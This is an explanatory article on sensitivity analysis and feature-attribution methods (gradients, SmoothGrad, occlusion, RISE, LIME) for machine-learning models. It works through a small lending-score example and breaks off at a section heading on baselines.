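# Sensitivity analysis for feature attribution: how the methods work, why they disagree, and how to compare and combine them

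## What sensitivity analysis asks about a prediction

Sensitivity analysis studies how a system's output depends on its inputs. Engineers and environmental scientists developed it to examine computer simulations, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to single predictions. They change an input, or calculate the effect of a small change, and record how much the prediction changes. Feature attribution reports the result as one number per input, which measures how much that input mattered.

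Here, the model is a function that takes in features and returns a number. A feature is one input, such as a column in a table (like an applicant's income), a pixel or patch of an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word). A model that sorts images into a thousand classes returns a thousand numbers, so the analyst picks the score of the class of interest. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as f, the input as x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the attribution as a second list of length d. For an image, the list has one entry per pixel, so people usually view it as a heatmap.

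An attribution describes the model, and it describes the world only through the model. If a hospital's risk model relies heavily on whether a patient takes a certain drug, a good attribution will show that reliance, but it won't show whether the drug harms the patient. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

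A local question about a model concerns one prediction, while a global question concerns the model's behaviour over a range of inputs. The answers can differ even in a simple case. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier on points in a plane where one class fills a triangle. Over the whole dataset, the two coordinates matter equally. But near either of the triangle's two shorter sides, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, while along the longest side it depends on both. Averaging local answers gives a global one, but a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half may average out to near zero.

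The most practical reason to want attributions is to check that a model is right for the right reasons. A classifier can score well by exploiting an accident of its training data, such as a background that happens to go with one class. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe one way to look for this, which is to compare the total attribution inside the box that contains the object with the total outside it. They see the need as greatest in medicine and self-driving cars. Other people want an explanation of a decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) gives the examples of a refused loan, a rejected application to an academic program and a recommendation for surgery, and notes that legal systems need answers to such "why?" questions to assign blame and responsibility. For either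 purpose, the attribution has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. An attribution that merely matches what a person finds plausible can mislead someone looking for a bug.

### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much did this feature matter?" has at least two meanings, and a linear model shows both of them clearly. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

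f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

One meaning is the feature's sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the feature changed. In a linear model, this is the coefficient wᵢ. The other is the feature's contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the feature. A feature can only account for a difference from something, so its contribution is measured against a baseline, a reference input x′ that represents the features being absent. In the linear model, the contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its baseline value.

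*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, and the baseline is zero for both.

| Investment | Amount | Sensitivity | Contribution |
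|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | $100,000 | 1.05 | $105,000 |
| x₂ | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |

(The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which is a slip, since its own total is $115,000.) The two columns on the right rank the investments in opposite order, so their rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the features on a scale from −1 to 1, is −1. Both columns are correct. An investor should use the sensitivities to decide where to put another dollar, which is x₂, and the contributions to see where the $115,000 came from, which is mostly x₁.

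The two quantities also respond differently to changes in the baseline and the units. If the baseline is instead a second investor with $100,000 in x₁ and nothing in x₂, the contribution of x₁ drops to zero and that of x₂ stays at $10,000. The order of the contributions reverses, but the sensitivities don't change. If we keep the zero baseline but measure x₁ in thousands of dollars, its coefficient becomes 1,050 and x₁ appears to be the more sensitive feature, although its contribution is still $105,000. A contribution therefore means little without its baseline, and a ranking of sensitivities means little unless the features share a unit, as pixels do but the columns of a table usually don't.

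Contributions in a linear model also add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, here 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 − 0. This property, called completeness, lets us speak of shares of a prediction. Sensitivities do not add up this way. Montavon and colleagues define sensitivity scores as squared derivatives, which in the investment example would sum to 1.05² + 10², or about 101, which is unrelated to the $115,000. In their words, the scores for an image of a car address "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?" *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also states that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function's value, not the value itself.

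Much of the confusion about attribution comes from using a number that answers one of these questions to answer the other. The vocabulary makes this mistake easy. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "feature relevance" and "feature contribution" among the names for the same kind of result. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, although both, in their usage, can concern a single prediction. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses "sensitivity analysis" for covering up parts of an image, a much larger change than the tiny ones a derivative describes.

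Ancona and colleagues think that people who want an explanation usually want contributions rather than sensitivities, and that seems right for the question "why this output?" The choice is less clear for a rejected loan applicant. If she wants to know what counted against her, she needs contributions, and she should ask which baseline they were measured against. Sensitivities are more useful for deciding what to change before she applies again, at least for the features she can change.

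In a linear model, one set of coefficients is enough to answer both questions. In a neural network, the output's sensitivity to a feature depends on the input, so there is no single coefficient to report or multiply. Each method handles this in its own way, and the methods often rank the same features differently.

### Where the methods came from

Sensitivity analysis predates its use in machine learning. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the statistical design of experiments and dates its start as a discipline to the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had enough computing power to run experiments on simulations. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same shift from laboratory and field experiments to computer experiments. The discipline has had its own conference series since 1995, according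 to the editorial *Sensitivity analysis* (2021).

Environmental modelling became one of the main fields to use sensitivity analysis. Of the papers reviewed in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), 78 came from environmental science and 65 from engineering. *Sensitivity analysis of environmental models*, by Pianosi, Beven and colleagues, lists calibration, uncertainty assessment and decision support among the uses. A modeller whose river simulation has dozens of uncertain settings wants to know which of them drive the predicted flood level and which she can safely fix at a default. Questions like hers are mostly global, since they concern the simulation over all plausible settings.

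In the 1990s researchers applied sensitivity analysis to neural networks. The two fit well because training a network already requires derivatives, and the same software can compute the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes. Together these partial derivatives form the gradient. Researchers were still mostly interested in global sensitivity. Baehrens and colleagues remark that neural-network work such as input pruning, which removes inputs a network can do without, judged each input over the whole dataset.

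"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" (2010) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the predicted class probability at that input alone, and noted that this resembles sensitivity analysis. The main test, from drug discovery, used a classifier trained on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, with each compound described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers computed gradients for 4,512 further compounds and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the five known to counteract mutation had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

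Local gradients then revealed a pattern that the averages had hidden. Epoxides, a common toxic substructure, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained them, but gradients just below zero in steroids. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, but nobody had given the classifier a rule about it. This is fairly good evidence that local gradients can recover real structure, although the chemistry was known beforehand and the features were few and meaningful. Sensitivity was also the right thing to measure here, because a drug chemist wants to know how to alter a molecule.

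Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) next applied sensitivity analysis to images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Using a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs, they computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and displayed its magnitude as an image called a saliency map. They motivated the method with a linear model, in which, they wrote, the magnitude of the weights "defines the importance" of the pixels. This treats importance as sensitivity, so a pixel with a large weight counts as important even when it is at its baseline value and contributes nothing to the linear score. They also described the map more carefully, as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object.

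The maps can locate objects to some extent. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but its system, unlike theirs, was trained on examples with the objects' locations marked. Simonyan and colleagues also had to extend each map to surrounding areas of similar colour, because it might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. And a map that locates an object does not necessarily show what makes up the score.

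### Interpretation as a form of sensitivity analysis

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting machine-learning models is sensitivity analysis applied to a particular kind of system. Like *The future of sensitivity analysis*, they define sensitivity analysis as the study of how any system's outputs relate to its inputs. They then describe machine learning as a chain of functions. A learning procedure takes data and training settings and produces a model. An explanation method takes the model, some data and its own settings and produces an explanation. On this account, every interpretation method measures how something late in the chain responds to something earlier, such as how a prediction responds to a feature or how a model's error responds to a training setting.

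As evidence, they list methods that machine-learning researchers reinvented. Splitting a function into the effects of single inputs and groups of inputs goes back to Hoeffding in 1948. Decades of sensitivity analysis build on this decomposition, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped parts of it under other names. Ablation analysis, the machine-learning term for changing training settings one at a time, closely resembles older one-factor-at-a-time designs.

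The claim is hard to refute because the definition is so wide, although Scholbeck and colleagues do not cover every conceivable interpretation or address causal questions. They also raise a more substantial difficulty, which is that the features of a machine-learning model tend to depend on one another, so many combinations never occur in the training data. An engineer can often run a simulation at any combination of settings and trust the result. In a machine-learning model, changing one feature alone can create an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output there may not reflect anything real.

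The most useful practice that machine learning could borrow from sensitivity analysis may be choosing a "setting" before choosing a method. Analysts first state whether they want to find the most influential inputs or identify those they can ignore, and this goal determines what importance means. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that in machine learning, the method itself often determines what importance means. An analyst who had to declare a setting first would be less likely to mistake a sensitivity for a contribution.

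### A running example

A function of three features is small enough to work through by hand and already troublesome:

f(a, b, c) = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c²

The function f can be read as a lender's score. Two guarantors promise to cover shares a and b of a loan, and c measures the applicant's income. The first term stops at 1 because cover beyond the whole loan is worth nothing to the lender. We want to explain the prediction at a = b = c = 1, where each guarantor has promised to cover the full loan. The first term is then 1 and the second is 0.3, so f = 1.3. The score is 0 when all three features are zero, so the difference to explain against that baseline is 1.3.

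The features a and b are substitutes. Either guarantor alone secures the loan, so losing one makes no difference, but losing both removes the whole first term. Their joint effect is therefore not the sum of their separate effects, which is the definition of an interaction, and it is far from obvious how to divide the credit between them. The promises also add up to twice what the lender needs, so the function is saturated, meaning the score no longer responds to small changes in a or b, even though they brought it to its current level. Molnar's chapter uses nearly the same capped sum to explain saturation and credits it to Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje.

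Income does not interact with another input in this way. The difficulty with c is that the score depends on it nonlinearly. The score becomes more sensitive to c as c increases, so its sensitivity at c = 1 is higher than at the smaller values c passes through to get there.

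## Measuring sensitivity with derivatives

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to differentiate the model. For a neural network, this takes four steps: choose an output score, run the model forward on the input, compute the derivatives of the score with respect to the features by working backward through the network, and reduce them to one number per feature. Software handles the middle two steps. The analyst decides how to do the first and last, and these choices can change which features rank highest.

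A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. Analysts can differentiate either the logit or the probability, and most prefer the logit. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, give the reason. If zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability, then

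∇pᵢ = pᵢ (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as pᵢ approaches 0 or 1, so a network that is certain of its answer looks insensitive to every feature. The factor pᵢ scales every feature's derivative equally, so it doesn't change their ranking, but the subtraction can. Suppose a network gives almost all its probability to dog breeds, and a patch of fur raises all their logits equally. The patch then has a large effect on the logit for "beagle" but almost none on the probability. The logit's gradient shows what raises the beagle score, while the probability's gradient shows what favours a beagle over the alternatives. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to represent a class, they used the logit because an image could raise the probability of its class just by lowering the scores of the others.

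The running example is small enough to differentiate by hand. The forward pass adds a and b to get 2, caps the sum at 1, squares c to get 1, and returns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The backward pass starts at the score and applies the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of the steps that lead back to each feature. At c = 1, c² rises twice as fast as c, and the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of c², so the derivative for c is 0.6. The features a and b affect the score only through the cap, which is flat above 1, so their derivatives are zero and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.6).

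A neural network works the same way with many more steps. Its most common component, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so during the backward pass it either leaves a derivative unchanged or replaces it with zero. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features, however many there are.

In a table, each feature has one derivative, and the analyst only has to decide whether to keep its sign. A colour pixel has three, one each for red, green and blue. To get one score per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) instead sums the squares of all the derivatives that belong to a feature, which in that paper is a word. The two rules can rank pixels differently. A pixel with derivatives (0.8, 0, 0) ranks above one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by largest magnitude, 0.8 to 0.5,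 but below it by sum of squares, 0.64 to 0.75.

Whether to keep a derivative's sign depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive derivative marks a pixel that supports the class. For photographs, they got clearer sensitivity maps from absolute values. A dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball.

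### What squared derivatives add up to

Squared derivatives are a common choice, partly because they have a tidy sum:

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, and the gradient's length is the steepest rate at which f can rise from the current input. The scores therefore divide up the steepness of the function, though they can be mistaken for shares of the prediction. In the running example they are 0, 0 and 0.36, so c receives the whole total of 0.36, while the prediction is 1.3. If the lender added 10 points to everybody's score, the prediction would be 11.3 and the squared derivatives would stay the same.

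Squaring also exaggerates differences, since a feature with twice the derivative gets four times the score. It ranks features in the same order as absolute values do, but the heatmap will look more concentrated. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) averages squared derivatives over the whole training set to get a global measure.

### Saturation and units

The gradient (0, 0, 0.6) makes the two guarantors look irrelevant, although their promises account for most of the score. The zeros are correct as sensitivities because the function is saturated at this input. But if the lender also recorded the applicant's shoe size and the model ignored it, shoe size would get a zero too. An analyst can't tell from the gradient alone whether the model never uses a feature or the feature's effect has saturated.

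Saturation can also make the ranking change abruptly. At a = b = 0.4, the sum is 0.8, below the cap, and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.6), so the guarantors rank ahead of income. At a = b = 0.6, the sum is above the cap and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.6), so income ranks first. Where a + b = 1 exactly, the derivative isn't defined, because the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Software uses one of the two values by convention, as it does for a ReLU whose input is exactly zero.

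The ranking also depends on units, as it did for the two investments. If the lender records income in units ten times larger, income's derivative rises from 0.6 to 6, which puts income ahead of both guarantors even at a = b = 0.4, and its squared derivative rises a hundredfold. Analysts can remove this dependence by multiplying each derivative by a measure of its feature's spread, such as the standard deviation in the training data. The result then depends on which data they use to measure the spread.

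### Why the gradients of deep networks are noisy

The gradient of an image classifier, displayed as a heatmap, usually looks grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels could really be central to the decision, but they suspect that the derivatives fluctuate with changes to the image that are too small to matter. To illustrate this, they took a photograph, added an imperceptible amount of random noise in small steps, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, and the first and last looked identical to a person. The derivatives for red, green and blue still changed considerably, even compared with the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

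Such jumps are expected in a ReLU network. Its output is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and a deep network has many of these kinks. Ordinary training penalizes incorrect outputs but does not directly penalize abrupt changes in slope.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out how the fluctuation grows with depth. They built networks with one input and 200 ReLUs per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which the value at one input doesn't help predict the value at the next.

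Their explanation is that a derivative is a sum over all the paths through the network's active units. For a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. The fraction of one input's active paths that the other shares therefore halves with every layer. After L layers the correlation between the two derivatives is 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 at ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry a signal past each layer. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the signals, it falls roughly as 1/√L, to about 0.1 at a hundred layers.

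These results hold for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as a network learns. They also concern typical pairs of inputs, whereas Smilkov and colleagues compared nearly identical ones. The theory makes noisy gradients unsurprising in deep networks, but it doesn't establish how much of the noise in a trained network's heatmap comes from this effect.

Another kind of noise appears when researchers retrain the same network. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of an image classifier on ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and other random choices during training, and all reached 87% to 89% accuracy. For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 gradient maps and measured how far the individual maps strayed from the average. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal.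 For a photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted in a single model's map could have almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map. Noise tended to increase with network depth and decrease with width.

Someone auditing one particular model needn't treat this variation as error, because thirty networks can reach the same answer in thirty ways, and each map may faithfully describe its own network. Woerl and colleagues are thinking of a different user, such as a pathologist who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which visual features predict a tumour's growth. A map that would change if she retrained the model is a poor guide to the disease.

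### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

If the derivative at a single point is erratic, the average over a neighbourhood should be more stable. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient there, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

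With σ = 0.5 in the running example, a + b has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71 across the noisy copies, so it falls below the cap of 1 in about 8% of them. The derivatives for a and b are 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest. The derivative for c is 0.6 times the noisy value of c, and it averages 0.6. SmoothGrad therefore gives about (0.08, 0.08, 0.6), so the guarantors now have nonzero scores.

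VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but reports the variance of each derivative instead of its mean:

VarGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ (∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ) − SmoothGradᵢ(x))²

In the example, with σ = 0.5, the VarGrad scores are about (0.07, 0.07, 0.09). The guarantors score nearly as high as income because their derivatives occasionally jump from 0 to 1. VarGrad thus measures how much a feature's sensitivity varies nearby, not how large it is. In a linear model, the sensitivities never vary, so every feature scores zero, however large its coefficient.

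Increasing the number of samples, n, only brings the average closer to its limit, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples. The noise level, σ, determines that limit, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out. As n grows, SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, in which each output is an average over nearby inputs. The choice of σ therefore depends on how large an input change the analyst wants to know about. The table shows the effect on the running example.

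| σ | SmoothGrad for a, b, c | VarGrad for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.60 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.23, 1.44 |

With little noise, SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient and so has the same saturation problem. Adding more noise gives the guarantors some attribution, but never more than income, because a + b falls below 1 at most half the time.

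Large noise also produces inputs that make no sense. At σ = 0.5, each guarantor promises more than the whole loan in half the copies and a negative amount in about 2% of them. The same problem occurs in images when noise pushes pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* argues that such samples add noise of their own and puts their share at up to 12.62%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping every noisy image within the valid range.

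For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues chose a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between an image's lowest and highest pixel values, though the best level varied by image. Judging by eye, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients in a random sample of 200 images, with highlights that stayed on the object. This shows that the maps are easier to read, but a map can look more plausible without being more faithful to the model. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answer to compare the maps with, and that smoothing might sharpen them for some other reason, such as affecting some textures more than others.

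*Saliency strikes back* (2023) offers more direct evidence that some of the grain is uninformative. Its method filters the finest detail out of the gradient, using a cut-off chosen for each combination of network and attribution method. This consistently improved the measured faithfulness of gradient-based maps. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the model's weights instead of its input, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

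### Derivatives for language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and a token can't change by a small amount, since nothing lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". But the model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it, and every later step is differentiable. Analysts therefore take derivatives with respect to the embeddings and reduce each token's list of derivatives to one number, usually its Euclidean norm. The norm is the most the score can change, per unit of distance, when the token's embedding moves a tiny amount in any direction. Most directions don't lead to an actual word, so the result describes how the model responds to inputs that no user could type.

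Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, build on this calculation by varying the output that they differentiate. Just before a language model predicts the next token, it holds a list of numbers y, its final hidden state, from which it calculates the logit of every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues choose a direction v in the space of these lists and define the influence of token t as

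Influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t

Whatever the direction, one backward pass gives the influence of every token in the input. Their three variants are three choices of v.

Semantic Scope points v at one chosen next token. The influence is then the length of the gradient of that token's logit, which is ordinary gradient saliency. Liu and colleagues used it on a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta to trace a prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

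Fisher Scope measures effects on the whole predicted distribution, which matters in translation, where several next words may be equally good. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the standard measure of how far a distribution has moved. It is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Because zero is its minimum, its first derivative there is zero for every token, and an ordinary gradient would be useless. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. They use the predicted probabilities to calculate the direction in which a small shift in y changes the distribution fastest, and take that direction as v. In one test, it accounted for only 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

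Temperature Scope measures the model's confidence. Lengthening y without changing its direction scales all the logits by the same factor and sharpens the distribution, so Liu and colleagues point v along y. They recommend this variant for forecasting series of numbers. When a model continued a chaotic series, the influential tokens lay in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, which suggests the model was copying what had followed similar patterns.

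Liu and colleagues tested the three Scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. They ranked the input tokens by influence, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zeros, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. They compared the Scopes with gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline. The best Scope did significantly better than the better of these two methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One of the remaining comparisons was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, translation with the larger Gemma model. The comparison slightly favoured the Scopes, because the researchers compared the best of three methods with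 the better of two and selected both using the same passages as in the test.

Most of the gain came from Fisher and Temperature Scope. Semantic Scope, the plain gradient, beat gradient times input in only half of the 12 combinations. Liu and colleagues find this surprising because Fisher and Temperature Scope use no information about which token is correct. They suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. A simpler reason may be that the test measures a log-probability, which depends on the logits of all the tokens, while Semantic Scope follows only one of them, though this may explain only part of the result.

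### When a small change is the right question

Plain gradients are attractive mainly because they are fast and simple. On the graphics card that Liu and colleagues used, a backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than half the time of the forward pass. SmoothGrad with 50 samples needs 50 of each. A plain gradient also needs no baseline or noise level, and the analyst evaluates it at the actual input, so it involves no off-distribution inputs. Sarpong and Commey maintain that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the gradient does depend on the choice of score, the units and the reduction to one number, but few methods have less to tune. Woerl and colleagues note that plain gradients were among the best performers in an early randomisation check, which tests whether a map changes when researchers scramble the network's weights.

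Above all, the gradient is exact for small changes, which are sometimes the ones that matter. For example, an engineer may want to know how a sensor's measurement error affects a prediction, or a security team may worry that somebody could fool a classifier by altering an image imperceptibly.

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know about larger changes, such as removing a word, an object in a photograph or a guarantor. The gradient can predict the effect only if the function stays roughly straight over that distance. In the experiments on language models, plain gradients were a fair guide even to a drastic change. Zeroing the tokens with the largest gradients did three to six times as much damage to the prediction as zeroing random ones. The advantage depended partly on the replacement, however. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of zeros with the smallest Gemma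 model, replacing random tokens did about four-fifths as much damage as replacing those with the largest gradients.

In the running example, the gradient becomes less accurate as the change grows. If income rises from 1 to 1.1, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.06, and the actual gain is 0.063. If income falls to zero, the gradient predicts a loss of 0.6, twice the true loss of 0.3. If both guarantors withdraw, the gradient predicts no loss, but the score drops by 1. To measure that loss, a lender has to remove both guarantors from the input and run the model again.

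## Measuring sensitivity by replacing or varying inputs

An analyst can measure how a large change to a feature affects a prediction by replacing the feature with a stand-in value, running the model again and recording how far the output falls. This needs no derivatives, so it works even when the model's internals are hidden. But each measurement requires at least one run of the model, and the result depends on the stand-in value and on which other features are still in place.

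### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value:

Occlusionᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

With d features, this takes d + 1 runs, one for the original input and one for each replacement. A single pixel rarely matters, so for images analysts slide a square across the picture and record the score at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* did this with a grey square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active part of the network's top layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification was more sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore not a reliable sign of influence on its output.

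The main settings are the size of the square and the step between positions. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used a 64-pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On their 224-pixel images, this gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions if the square stays inside the picture. Because the squares overlap, the analyst also needs a rule for combining their results. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds up the relative drops in the score for all the squares that cover a pixel, then rescales the map to sum to 1. Pixels near the border fall under fewer squares, so they get lower totals unless the squares run past the edge.

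In the running example, replacing each feature by 0 gives scores of (0, 0, 0.3). Income's score now equals the actual drop in output without it. The guarantors still score 0, even though replacing both together lowers the output by 1. Replacing one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other. These are common in images, where a network may recognise a face from either eye.

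Testing inputs in pairs would detect the two guarantors' joint effect, but it takes d(d − 1)/2 more runs and would miss any groups of three or four inputs that substitute for one another. An image divided into a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of patches and more than 500 trillion possible groups, so analysts who want to detect joint effects have to sample the groups.

### Random masking

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, hides many parts of an image at once, at random. A mask M has a 1 for every pixel it keeps and a 0 for every pixel it hides, and x ⊙ M is the image after masking. The score of pixel i is the average output over the masks that keep it:

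RISEᵢ(x) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1] ≈ (1 / (N · E[Mᵢ])) Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖ,ᵢ

The right-hand side is the estimate from N random masks. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by filling a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros with equal probability, enlarging it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropping it at a random offset. Masking every pixel independently would produce speckled images that can distort a classifier's output, and would allow far too many possible masks to sample well. The smooth enlargement leaves some pixels dimmed rather than hidden. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that we must omit this step for the score to be exactly the mean output with the pixel kept.

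Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. In a photograph of several sheep, the resulting maps showed that the network recognised only the white ones as sheep and classified a black one as a cow.

In the running example, suppose each feature has an even chance of being replaced by 0. When a is kept, the first term is always 1 and the second averages 0.15, so a scores 1.15. The same holds for b. When c is kept, the second term is 0.3 and the first is 1 in three cases out of four, so c scores 1.05. The guarantors now rank ahead of income because some masks hide both guarantors.

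These scores are hard to interpret as amounts, though, because a feature that the model ignores gets the average output over all masks, which is 0.9 here. Only differences from 0.9 are meaningful. The large constant also adds noise, because it multiplies random variation in how often the sample keeps a pixel. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) compared RISE's maps with the ones it gave after 10,000 runs and found that the rank correlation averaged only 0.73 even after 7,000 runs.

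### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses the same kind of random masking but fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They generate versions z of the input with random parts missing, run the model on each, and choose the linear function g of the parts present that minimises

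Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, so versions closer to the original input get more weight, and the width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, the Lasso, a standard selection procedure, picks K parts. Ordinary least squares then finds their coefficients, which are the attribution.

The choice of σ can decide the ranking. In the running example there are only eight combinations of features kept and features replaced by 0, so we can use them all. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance and we keep all three features, the coefficients are:

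| Width σ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With a narrow width, only the versions missing one feature have any weight, so the result is the same as occlusion's. A wide one gives more weight to the versions missing both guarantors. Income ranks first at σ = 1 and last at σ = 2, and the analyst can't tell from the model which width is right.

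Ribeiro and colleagues drew 5,000 samples to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Each explanation of a large image network took about ten minutes. They consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting the linear model introduces several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

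LIME also depends on how the analyst divides the input. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches can't explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, no linear function may fit it well. The analyst can at least measure how closely the linear function matches the model on the samples and report that with the attribution.

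The method is good at exposing accidental patterns in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in the messages' headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

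### What to put in place of a missing feature

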